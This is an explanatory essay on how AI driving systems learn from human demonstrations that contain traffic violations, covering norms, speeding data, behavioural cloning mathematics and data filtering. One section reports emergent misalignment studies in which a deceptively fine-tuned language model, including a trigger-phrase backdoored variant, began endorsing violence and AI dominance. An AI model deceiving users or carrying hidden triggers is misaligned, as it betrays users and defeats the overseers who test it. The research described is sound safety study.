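# Whose values AI decision systems should encode when human data contains risky or norm-violating behaviour

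## What people do, what they approve of, and what the law says

Many AI systems that make decisions learn from records of human conduct. A driving system trains on video and sensor logs from cars driven by people, and a trading system can train on the orders that traders placed. This method is useful because nobody can write down everything a competent driver does at a busy junction, but cameras record millions of people doing it every day. The same people also speed, roll through stop signs and jump lights, and the records include this conduct too. Whoever builds a system from them has to settle, on purpose or by default, which parts the system should reproduce.

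In *Good robots must not be made to learn from bad human habits* (October 2023), Financial Times columnist Gillian Tett described driving behind a self-driving car in San Francisco that halted at every stop sign, braked at amber lights and stayed below the speed limit. She had to do the same, which somewhat irritated her because, like most drivers, she had until then gently skirted the rules. She asked whether machines should copy an idealised version of human behaviour, in which everybody observes traffic law, or the real one, in which drivers creep through stop signs, and who should decide. She compared Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, whose engineers had, roughly speaking, worked from preset principles, with Tesla, which had turned to training on video of real drivers. She expected the same choice to reach finance, where a system could follow top-down rules or mimic people who bend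 rules for profit.

Tett's column simplifies the contrast between the companies, since Waymo also needs to know how people break the law. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) gives the example of a system that detects a car accelerating towards a red light and prepares to yield. The system needs an accurate record of other drivers' violations to predict what they will do. Tett's question is about how the system should choose its own manoeuvres, which requires a standard that such a record does not supply.

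### Some terms

A demonstration is a recording of human behaviour that engineers use as a training example, such as ten seconds of video of a driver approaching a stop sign, paired with the driver's steering and pedal inputs. A policy, in the machine learning sense, is a function that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, it could take the sign, the car's distance from it and the cross traffic, and output how hard to brake.

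Social psychologists, following Robert Cialdini, distinguish two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people say one ought to do. A violation is behaviour that breaks a stated standard. Any claim of a violation needs to name the standard, because the same manoeuvre can break the law and still satisfy the injunctive norm.

The last distinction is between driver assistance, where a human must supervise and remains responsible, and automated driving, where the system does the driving. *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values*, from Monash Lens, explains that engineers grade vehicles on six levels, from no automation to full automation, but whether a human must supervise matters most here. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, describes a clear case of driver assistance in the chapter *Cars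 that learn from humans*. On a test drive in April 2023, Musk sat in the driver's seat and tapped the accelerator when he thought the car was yielding too readily at a four-way stop. Waymo's cars, by contrast, carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Someone in an assisted car can brake if it starts to roll through a stop sign, but how a driverless car handles the sign is decided before the passenger gets in.

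### Unsafe, unlawful, disapproved of

People often treat these three properties as one. They come apart in ordinary traffic all the time.

A driver reaches a stop sign at an empty rural junction, sees clear road both ways and rolls through at walking pace. This is unlawful where the law requires a full stop, but it adds almost no danger and few onlookers would mind. Speeding to keep up with traffic is also unlawful and does add danger, yet many drivers think it is right. In focus groups for *Attitudes towards Speeding* (2026), a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the American motoring club's research charity, one participant repeated another's phrase: legally a little over the limit, but morally at the pace of everybody else.

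Crossing a solid line to give a cyclist room is unlawful where the traffic code makes no exception for it. But when the oncoming lane is clear, it is the safer way to pass, and most people watching would approve. Tailgating, by contrast, can be lawful if a loosely worded statute does not plainly forbid the gap, even when the driver is close enough to intimidate the person in front. It is still unpleasant, and risky if the car in front brakes.

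Some drivers also disapprove of others for keeping to the speed limit, which is lawful and, on most roads, safe. Participants in the AAA Foundation's groups described driving near the limit as an annoyance to others, and one thought that people who stuck strictly to it were "being uppity".

An engineer who filters driving demonstrations for legality, safety or other drivers' approval cannot assume that the remaining clips will meet the other two standards. Removing every unlawful clip also removes drivers who break a rule to pass a cyclist considerately. Removing only the clips that led to a near miss leaves in unlawful rolling stops, and a filter based on other drivers' complaints would remove motorists driving exactly at the speed limit.

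### How often drivers break the law

The best measurements of speeding on city streets come from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Over ten days in May 2023, its driverless cars recorded the speeds of vehicles around them in San Francisco and Phoenix, making more than a million observations. Drivers exceeded the limit between 27% and 47% of the time, depending on the road's limit, and exceeded it by more than 5 mph between 7% and 21% of the time. Axios' *Waymo's monitoring your driving speed in San Francisco* (2023) gives 33% for the city's 25 and 30 mph roads, toward the lower end of the range. Tett's column rounded the results to "half the time", which matches only the top of the range.

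A second study, *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025), used a stricter method. It covered two dry weekdays in September 2024 and counted only vehicles in free-flowing traffic, and only oncoming ones, since a Waymo keeping to the speed limit might slow the cars behind it. Between 33% and 49% of drivers were speeding. The 85th percentile speed, which 85% of vehicles do not exceed, was 3.6 to 7.2 mph above the limit. All three authors work for Waymo, and two days is a short sample, though the figures are close to those from the year before.

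Fewer than half of the vehicles Waymo measured exceeded the speed limit, so the median vehicle was within it. On those streets, the descriptive norm in the strict sense was to obey the limit, though only a slim majority did so. Yet AAA (2026) reports that three in ten American drivers agree that "No one actually drives the speed limit". That statement might be closer to the truth on freeways, but Waymo measured only surface streets.

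Carscoops, a motoring news site, cites the finding in the AAA Foundation's report that 79% of Americans speed at least occasionally. That is a share of people over a long period, whereas Waymo's figures are shares of observations. For a system that trains on ordinary traffic, the share of observations is the relevant figure because it is closer to what the demonstrations will contain.

The evidence on stop signs is less clear. *Tesla's Unveiling of FSD V12*, a post on the vendor Tesery's blog, reports that fewer than 0.5% of drivers stop fully and attributes the figure to Musk's demonstration of version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. This is a company's claim reported second-hand, so it deserves little weight as a measurement. It also fits poorly with what drivers report seeing. In a national survey reported in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026), 47%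 said that other drivers in their neighbourhood always or almost always come to a complete stop at stop signs, and only 18% said they hardly ever or never do. Part of the gap may come from how a stop is defined, since a sensor registers a final crawl of one or two miles per hour that a neighbour would call a stop. According to Teslarati, which drew on Isaacson's account, American safety officials were then studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to creep at stop signs as people do.

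### What drivers condemn and what they admit

The index by Zhang and Steinbach is the AAA Foundation's annual survey, now in its eighteenth edition. They questioned 2,699 active licensed drivers in July and August 2025 and weighted the responses to match the national population. They asked how dangerous each behaviour was, whether people important to the respondent would approve of it, and whether the respondent had done it in the past 30 days.

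| Behaviour | Expect disapproval | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Did it in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 83% | 48% | 48% |
| Driving through a light that had just turned red | 95% | 78% | 28% |
| Switching lanes quickly or following very closely | 96% | 90% | 22% |
| Reading a text or email on a phone | 94% | 91% | 38% |

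Claims Journal (2015) quoted a spokesperson for AAA in Chicago who, discussing a much earlier edition, called the pattern "do as I say, not as I do". The table supports that charge better for some behaviours than for others. On residential speeding, 90% of drivers expect disapproval and 37% have done it, so at least 27% must fall into both groups. But 61% think it very dangerous, and because 61% and 37% add up to only 98%, there may be almost no overlap between those drivers and the ones who speed. The evidence is stronger for reading a phone, because at least 29% of drivers called it very or extremely dangerous and had done it within the month.

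The middle of the table records what respondents thought people important to them would think, which is a perceived injunctive norm and may differ from their own view. Condemnation of speeding is also much weaker when the question is asked differently. In focus groups for the AAA Foundation, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) found that participants distinguished "technical" speeding, which begins 1 mph over the limit, from socially unacceptable speeding, which for most began around 10 mph over. One participant said that 25 mph really means 30. The researchers also surveyed more than 16,000 drivers, and 49% agreed that driving with the flow of traffic was safer for them than obeying the limit.

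Much of this tolerance seems to come from the police. Steinbach and colleagues found that drivers typically expect enforcement to begin 10 to 12 mph over the limit, and many treat speeding as starting there. The Streetsblog SF opinion piece *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025) says that "an enforcement norm has become a behavioral norm." If that is right, what drivers call acceptable partly reflects what officers let pass and would change if officers enforced the limit differently, so it is weak evidence of what drivers value.

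There is probably no single injunctive norm, either. Steinbach and colleagues statistically grouped their respondents into five mindsets, ranging from the 21% who regard keeping to the speed limit as part of being a responsible person to the 16% who believe the driver alone should decide how fast to go. The largest group, at 26%, generally follows limits but wants discretion for experienced drivers. No group is close to a majority, so a developer who promises to encode "what people approve of" must still specify whose approval counts.

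### One street, four target speeds

Suppose a self-driving car must choose a speed on a residential street with a 30 km/h limit, parked cars on both sides and children nearby. The speeds below are illustrative.

If the standard is common practice, the engineers record traffic speeds and choose a statistic from the distribution, and the result depends on that choice. Traffic engineers often use the 85th percentile. Campolettano and colleagues found that speeds at that percentile exceeded the limit by roughly 6 to 12 km/h, so 38 km/h is a plausible value here, although the streets they studied had higher limits. The median might well be 30 km/h or lower.

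If the standard is stated approval, they run a survey. Residents might put the fastest acceptable speed at 35 km/h. Drivers passing through might accept a higher speed. Simply adding the American threshold of about 10 mph to the limit would give 46 km/h, which is faster than most of those drivers actually go.

The law gives 30 km/h.

The standard of least harm takes more working out. Campolettano and colleagues use a formula from the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik, in which a change in the mean speed of traffic from μ to μ′ multiplies the rate of crashes by

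λ = e^(β(μ′ − μ)),

with speeds in km/h and β = 0.08 for fatal crashes. Bringing the mean down from 38 to 30 km/h gives e^(−0.64), or about 0.53, which is 47% fewer fatal crashes. Going on from 30 to 20 km/h gives e^(−0.8), or about 0.45, a further cut of 55%. Elvik's coefficients describe whole traffic streams, so for one car on one street they are a rough guide. The direction is not in much doubt, however. Campolettano and colleagues cite a review of 40 European cities in which lowering limits to 30 km/h went with 37% fewer deaths on average. On a street like this one, a planner who cared mainly about the children might settle on 20 km/h.

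But following the formula strictly would mean parking the car, since harm is lowest at a standstill. To arrive at 20 km/h, somebody has to decide how much of the passengers' time a given reduction in risk is worth, and that is as much a value judgement as deferring to the survey or to the sign.

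## How copying human behaviour copies its violations

An engineer who trains a car by imitation does not have to choose among those four speeds. The car learns its speed from the drivers in the data, along with their mixture of caution and lawbreaking. The basic technique, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the action the human took in each recorded situation. If the driver rolled through a stop sign, the policy is trained to predict that, just as it would be trained to predict a full stop.

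### From recordings to a policy

The engineers start with pairs. Each pair holds a situation s (what the cameras showed, the car's speed, the intended route) and the action a that the driver took in it (steering, throttle, brake). Call the whole collection D. The policy π, usually a neural network, gives every possible action in a situation a probability π(a|s), and training adjusts the network until the actions that drivers really took get high probabilities. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, write the goal as finding the π that maximises

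E₍ₛ,ₐ₎∼D [log π(a|s)],

which is the average, over all the recordings, of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the driver's action.

To find the winning policy, take one situation that comes up many times in D, and let p(a) be the share of drivers who took action a there. That situation contributes Σ p(a) log π(a) to the total, and a little algebra turns the sum into

−H(p) − KL(p‖π).

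The first term, the entropy of the drivers' behaviour, does not depend on the policy, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the drivers' shares. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the policy scores best when π = p. If 2% of drivers jump the light in some situation, the ideal clone will jump it with a probability of 2%.

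Real networks only approximate this, because no two moments on the road are identical and the network has to generalise. In practice, it matches how often drivers take each action across situations that its inputs do not distinguish. If drivers stop when a car is coming and roll through when the road is clear, and the cameras show whether a car is coming, a good clone will learn to do the same.

### One stop sign, four clones

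Suppose that 70% of the demonstrations at a stop sign roll through at 5 km/h and 30% stop, and that nothing in the recordings distinguishes the two groups beforehand. If the policy gives rolling a probability of q, its score is

0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this function is 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7, where the score peaks at about −0.61. A more law-abiding policy that rolls only 10% of the time scores −1.64. A policy that never rolls obeys the law perfectly but gets the lowest possible score, minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to something drivers did. A policy that never stops also scores minus infinity.

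The car's behaviour then depends on how the engineers turn probabilities into a single action, which can look like a minor technical choice.

| How the policy sets its speed | Speed at the line | Approaches that break the law |
|---|---|---|
| Draws at random from the learned frequencies | 5 km/h or 0 | 70% |
| Takes the likeliest action | 5 km/h | 100% |
| Predicts one number, trained on squared error | 3.5 km/h | 100% |
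| Draws from a fitted bell curve | spread around 3.5 km/h | about 94% |

Always choosing the most likely action avoids random behaviour, which few people want in a car, but it turns a habit of 70% of drivers into a fixed rule. If 70% of drivers had stopped, the same policy would always stop, and copying them would have removed the minority's violations.

The third row comes from a set-up that Huang and colleagues describe as common, in which the network outputs one number and training minimises the squared gap between that number and the driver's action. Here training minimises 0.7(x − 5)² + 0.3x², which gives the average, 3.5 km/h. That speed is unlawful, and no driver in the data chose it. Even if only 10% of drivers rolled, the prediction would be 0.5 km/h, which still isn't a stop.

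Huang and colleagues wanted a policy that could express a range of human behaviour, so they fitted a normal distribution to the actions instead. For the stop sign, the best fit has a mean of 3.5 km/h and a standard deviation of about 2.3 km/h. If every sampled speed at or below zero counts as a stop, the car stops on about 6% of approaches, whereas 30% of the people it learned from stopped.

Tesla's August 2023 demonstration of version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software was much like this. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk's statement that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed without halting and drove over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, responded with the doubtful 0.5% figure for drivers who stop fully. If that figure were right,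 a behavioural clone that sampled from human actions would stop fully about once in 200 approaches, and one that always chose the most likely action would never do so. Musk added that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted, which suggests that imitation alone had not produced a legal stop. However, one livestreamed drive is not enough evidence to establish why the car failed to halt.

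On the same drive, the car almost ran a red light before Musk intervened. Drivers sometimes run red lights, but they stop at the great majority of them, so the frequency of violations in the data is a less likely explanation here. Models trained to copy people also commit violations that the people they copy did not.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a car that has learned to drive by copying humans drifts half a metre towards the kerb. Its camera now shows a view that is rare in recordings of competent drivers, so its next prediction is less reliable and the car may drift further.

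Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the clone makes a mistake at any one step while it is in situations the human would visit, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes had no effect on what came next, one would expect Tε of them. But after a first mistake the clone may be in unfamiliar territory and get every remaining step wrong. There are T steps at which the first mistake can happen, each with a chance of about ε and a cost of up to T, so the total can reach T²ε. In the form of a theorem,

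J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of a drive, π is the clone and π* is the human.

For a policy that steers five times a second for one minute, T is 300. With an error rate of one in a thousand, independent mistakes would average 0.3 in total, while the bound is 90. The bound is a worst case and most clones will do much better, but Ross and colleagues cite constructed problems in which total error does grow with the square of T.

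Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The engineers train a first policy on the expert's recordings, let it drive, and record the situations it gets into. The expert then says what he or she would have done in each situation. The engineers add these answers to the data, train again on everything, and repeat. This gives the clone examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Its extra cost then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a single mistake at little extra cost.

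Ross and colleagues tried both methods on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps by the human player, because the laps were similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. Similarly, in a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the clone often got stuck right up against one.

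However, DAgger does not correct violations that the expert commits willingly. The first term on the right of the inequality, J(π*), is the human's own cost. If that cost counts unlawful stops, the term includes the human's unlawful stops. Further labelling does not remove them, because an expert who rolls through stop signs will recommend rolling in the new situations as well.

### Predicting the driver for the wrong reason

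A clone can also predict its driver's actions accurately while relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two hypothetical networks learn from the same drives. The first sees the road and the dashboard, and the second sees only the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. It fails when it has to drive, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it had to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian ahead.

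De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in several simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the inputs. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted held-out expert moves better but scored worse when it played. They also report results by Wang and colleagues from a photorealistic driving game, which compared two clones that were identical except that one received the car's recent path.

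| | Perplexity (prediction error) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Drivers who were braking a moment ago are usually still braking, so the recent path predicts braking very well even though it is a poor reason to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this reliance on the previous action the copycat problem and treats it as a specific but widespread form of causal confusion.

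A network that learns to drive from recordings may fail to stop at stop signs even if every driver in the data made a full legal stop. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), an account of Waymo's early work on this kind of learning, explains that a network with access to its past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down. In the recordings this prediction is right every time, because the driver has always begun to slow. When the network drives, nobody has begun to slow the car, and it "will therefore never stop for a stop sign". Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to look for other cues. In later tests, both with the stop sign drawn in and with it left out, the final model responded correctly in all 20 scenarios.

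De Haan and colleagues propose a more general solution. They train one network to act under many assumptions about which inputs matter. The recordings alone don't contain enough information to identify the right assumption, so they either ask the expert about cases where the resulting policies would act differently, or let the policies act and compare the results.

### Ten thousand safe demonstrations

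*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives a small example in which the learned policy is much less safe than the person who gave the demonstrations, even though every demonstration was safe.

Zhou and Li use a grid of 8 by 8 cells, some of them unsafe, in which an agent has to get from the upper-left corner to the lower-right one. At each step the agent has a 20% chance of moving at random instead of in its chosen direction, so even the expert, which follows the best policy for the true rewards, enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%. Zhou and Li then gave a learning algorithm 10,000 of the expert's demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The learned policy entered an unsafe cell with probability 82.6%.

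The algorithm was apprenticeship learning rather than behavioural cloning. Apprenticeship learning is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain the expert's behaviour and then acts on them. The algorithm correctly inferred from the demonstrations that the goal area was valuable. But it had no example of anyone entering an unsafe cell and suffering the consequences, so it valued those cells about the same as their ordinary neighbours, and the resulting policy went straight through them. The increase from 24.6% to 82.6% therefore came from the absence of failures in the demonstrations, which contained no violations to copy. An expert with a 24.6% risk would fail in about one run in four, but the set of 10,000 clean runs left out all of those failures.

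The same thing happened with an explicit speed limit. In a second test a car had to climb out of a valley, with limits on its speed near the two summits. None of the 2,000 demonstrations broke a limit, but the learned policy did so with probability 69.2%, because it raced up the wrong slope to gather momentum. (The algorithm had not fully converged in that test, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

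Zhou and Li wrote down the safety requirement, checked each candidate policy against it, and fed the failures back to the learner as negative examples. When they capped the probability of entering an unsafe cell at 20%, the grid-world policy's probability was 19.0%. With a 5% cap, it was 4.2%. Someone had to choose the cap because it could not be derived from the demonstrations. That is still true when the demonstrations include only good behaviour, and the learner may then not learn that some outcomes are bad.

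### Penalties on top of imitation

Bansal and colleagues at Waymo trained a model purely to copy about 60 days of continuous expert driving, but it still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. The recordings contained no collisions, so the engineers created some by shifting the car's recorded position by up to half a metre, turning its heading, and fitting a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of these altered paths hit other cars or left the road, and the engineers added penalties for doing either.

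In a simulated test of passing a parked car, the clone and most of the intermediate versions collided about half the time. The final version, whose training also left out the human's example in a random half of cases, collided in 10%. Yet the plain clone was better at predicting what human drivers did. Bansal and colleagues concluded that such comparisons, known as open-loop tests because the policy never drives, can mislead. The test that matters is a closed-loop one, in which the policy's actions affect the situations it faces next.

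In these tests, all versions, including the plain clone, did well at stop signs and red lights in 20 simple scenarios of each, presumably partly because the recorded drivers were experts. None of the added penalties were for breaking traffic law, although Bansal and colleagues suggested that engineers could later restrict the policy's choices to lawful speeds.

Four years later, a Waymo team replaced hand-made collisions with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions in simulation and learns from a numerical reward. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and maximised a weighted sum of the reward and the same log-likelihood that defines behavioural cloning. The reward covered only closeness to other objects and to the edge of the road, so the policy had to learn everything else about good driving from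 the human data.

A segment counted as a failure if the car collided or left the road during ten seconds of simulated driving. On the hardest 1% of segments, the policy cloned from human driving failed 5.79% of the time, the policy trained only by reinforcement learning failed 4.33%, and the policy trained with both methods failed 2.59%. Across all segments, the difference was smaller, with failure rates of 3.64% for the cloned policy and 2.81% for the combined one. The combined policy also made less progress along its route.

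Lu and colleagues say that their policy gets no reward for following traffic rules and learns to follow them through imitation. It learns drivers' lapses the same way, and there are signs that adding a reward for safety alone may weaken compliance with some rules. In a small sample of failures, the policy trained with both imitation and a safety reward had 7 in which it strayed into another lane and then crashed, while a policy trained by imitation alone had none. The imitation-only policy had more sideswipes and went off the road more often. These numbers are tiny and leave out lane violations that did no harm. But a reward based only on collisions gives a policy no direct incentive to respect lane markings, so only the imitation of human drivers encouraged it to do so.

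### Driving models in 2026

Many current research systems are end-to-end, meaning that one network turns camera images into a planned path or control commands. Their designers often use imitation first and then reinforcement learning. *CLEAR* (2026), for example, first trains its policy on about 3.1 million recorded samples. The policy then trains in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it earns reward for completing its route. A collision, a red-light violation or a stop-sign violation brings a penalty and ends the attempt. *CLEAR* therefore builds these rules into the reward, whereas Lu and colleagues relied on the data to supply them.

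Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* that the quality of human demonstrations limits imitation, and that reinforcement learning hits a ceiling when it starts from a model trained by imitation, because it depends on that model. They train imitation and reinforcement learning in parallel branches instead, and say that their system can correct poor decisions by the human experts.

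It is hard to tell how often any of these systems breaks the law, because the usual measures combine legal compliance with other things. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score 10.29% above that of the previous reinforcement-learning method, but this is a composite score that doesn't show the number of violations. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) claims improved safety and regulatory compliance after reinforcement learning in simulation. Its measures include collisions, leaving the road and time to collision, but not running red lights or speeding.

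A few papers do give figures for particular rules. In *RedLight-VLA* (2026), a cloned model overran the stop line at red lights in 7.3% of cases. The paper attributes this to braking for lights being such a small part of the data that errors there barely affect the overall score. Giving those moments more weight and training the network explicitly to recognise the light and the line, without reinforcement learning, reduced the rate modestly, to 6.8%. False stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

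Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, followed imitation learning with reinforcement learning based on written rules. They turned parts of the UK Highway Code into three automatic checks, on speed, following distance and giving way. The model failed 7.1% of the checks that applied after imitation alone, and 2.4% after the second stage. The test used recorded simulator data, and the model did not drive. Training and testing used the same checks, so the result shows that the model learned the encoded rules but is weaker evidence that it follows the Highway Code as a whole.

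Their reward sets a compromise between law and habit that can favour copying the expert over obeying a rule. Each applicable rule scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if it does not. The reward averages these scores, adds a small bonus for passes, and subtracts the squared distance between the action and the expert's. When one rule applies, obeying it rather than breaking it adds 2.05 points. The throttle runs from 0 to 1, so differing from the expert's throttle loses at most 1 point, and obeying the rule earns more. When all three rules apply, obeying one of them adds only about 0.68. If the expert had the throttle at 0.9 and the lawful choice was 0, copying the expert would earn more, because the deviation subtracts 0.81. Such a large gap may be rare, but when it arises, the reward's weights determine whether obeying the rule or copying the expert earns more.

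The lowest scores come from *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 planners in simulated scenes built around 34 traffic signs. In some scenes, the forbidden turn was the shortest way to the destination. A planner succeeded only if the car obeyed the sign and also arrived. Standard planners, some trained by imitation, some by reinforcement learning and some following simple hand-written rules, succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. Cars that obeyed the sign and then got stuck also counted as failures, so these results do not show a violation rate above 90%.

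Smirnova and colleagues then took PlanT-2, an imitation planner that had scored 5.9%, and trained it further on trajectories that all obeyed the sign and reached the destination. Its score rose to 72.3%. Part of the improvement must come from a new input that identified the sign in force, but the training method was imitation both times. This suggests that imitation does not inherently favour breaking rules and that its results depend heavily on whose driving it copies.

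### When a narrow violation spreads

Training a language model on one kind of bad conduct can lead to other kinds. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions.

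In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Because the insecure code was identical, the security holes alone cannot explain the change. The difference was whether the assistant was deceiving someone. In a further test, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. The model gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present, so an ordinary test without it would have missed them.

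Other researchers soon produced the same effect with different training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, and saw misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, even in some small models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced much of the change to internal features associated with a "toxic persona", and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse it. Most likely, the models learned what sort of character would behave as the examples did, and then behaved like that character on other subjects.

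This suggests that a clone may do more than match the frequency of human behaviour in each situation separately. Because a network shares its parameters across situations, learning a violation in one can alter its behaviour in another, and the context that makes the violation innocent or guilty can matter as much as the act. Whether this happens in driving is an open question. The idea is not far-fetched, since Dagda and colleagues built their driving policy on a pretrained vision-language model. But Betley and colleagues scored written answers, and most drivers who roll through an empty junction are not deceiving anyone.

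## Choosing and labelling the examples to learn from

A clone's driving depends on whose driving it copies, so one way to improve it is to choose better drivers, which Tesla said it did. According to *Cars that learn from humans*, Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, said a network trained on customers' video would not merely match the average driver, because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the videos that passed became the training data.

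The chapter gives a figure of 10 million frames by early 2023. Teslarati and Tett's column, both drawing on the book, say 10 million clips, which would be far more footage. If the clip figure is right and a grader spent 30 seconds on each clip, one pass would take about 83,000 hours, or some 40 people working full-time for a year, so second opinions were probably rare.

### What "well" meant

Uber's star ratings come from passengers, who notice hard braking and wrong turns but are less likely to notice that the car passed too close to a cyclist. A passenger who is late may even prefer a driver who rolls through an empty junction. So the graders in Buffalo were judging driving by whether they thought a passenger would approve of it. Musk's instruction did not mention the law. In a demonstration that impressed him, a car steered round bins, fallen cones and debris, crossing lane lines and breaking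 some rules where it had to.

Musk also chose to measure progress by the number of miles a car drove before its human driver intervened. The team displayed this number on 85-inch screens and struck a gong whenever they fixed a recurring cause of interventions. If taps on the accelerator count as interventions, like Musk's on the April 2023 test drive, a car scores worse for waiting long enough to annoy its driver but not for rolling through a stop sign when the driver doesn't mind.

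In Isaacson's account, Tesla does all the checking itself. He mentions no written definition of good driving and no outside review of the grades. Tett writes that regulators with access to the code could in theory inspect preset rules, but would find it harder to monitor a system that learned by mimicry. Regulators could still ask Tesla for a sample of the accepted clips and count the unlawful stops.

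Later testimony concerns a different job, reviewing footage of cars that Full Self-Driving had driven. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla labellers and a former engineer. Five of the employees said clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as a low priority. One described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Four said managers often launched new projects after a news report or social media post had shown the software making a mistake. Reuters did not review the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. If these accounts are right, what Tesla treated as bad driving depended partly on which mistakes had drawn bad publicity.

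### What a filter does to the data

Let p(a|s) be the share of drivers who take action a in situation s, and let k(s, a) be the chance that the filter keeps such a demonstration. The share of demonstrations from situation s that survive is

K(s) = Σₐ p(a|s) k(s, a).

Filtering then changes two things:

p′(a|s) = p(a|s) k(s, a) / K(s), and p′(s) ∝ p(s) K(s).

If the engineers keep every full stop and delete every rolling stop, all the remaining examples are full stops, which is what they want. As a side effect, each situation loses examples in proportion to how often people misbehaved in it, so the places where almost everybody breaks the law nearly vanish from the training data.

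In the stop-sign example, 70% of drivers rolled through and 30% stopped. This time, let the recordings show whether a car was crossing.

| 100 approaches | Car crossing | Road clear |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 27 | 3 |
| Rolled through at 5 km/h | 3 | 67 |

The filter keeps the 30 full stops. The road was clear in 70% of the original approaches but in only 10% of those stops. A network could predict the remaining clips by stopping for signs, which is right in all 30, or by stopping for crossing cars, which is right in 27. The rest of the training data favours the second rule, because at junctions without signs drivers stop for crossing cars and otherwise carry on.

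Without the three drivers who stopped on a clear road, both habits fit the remaining examples perfectly. The network then has no example of anyone slowing for this sign at an empty junction, because the filter has also deleted the drivers who slowed to walking pace. The car might go through at full speed, which is much worse than the rolling stop the engineers wanted to remove.

They can restore the balance by giving more weight to the rare cases. Here each clear-road stop would have to count about 23 times (70/3), and each stop for a crossing car about 1.1 times (30/27). But the network would then learn how to behave at empty junctions from only three people, and if one of them had stopped to read a message, it would learn from that stop too.

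Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, deliberately created a false cue of this kind in text. They filtered restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4, without changing any labels, so that reviews mentioning the ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. A language model trained on the remaining reviews lost accuracy on test reviews with the opposite pattern, because it had learned to treat a mention of ambience as praise. The mistake was easy to make, since each review carried tags naming its topics and the pattern had no exceptions. A filter on driving data would usually leave some exceptions, like the three drivers above.

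### Filtering by outcome, by rule or by grader

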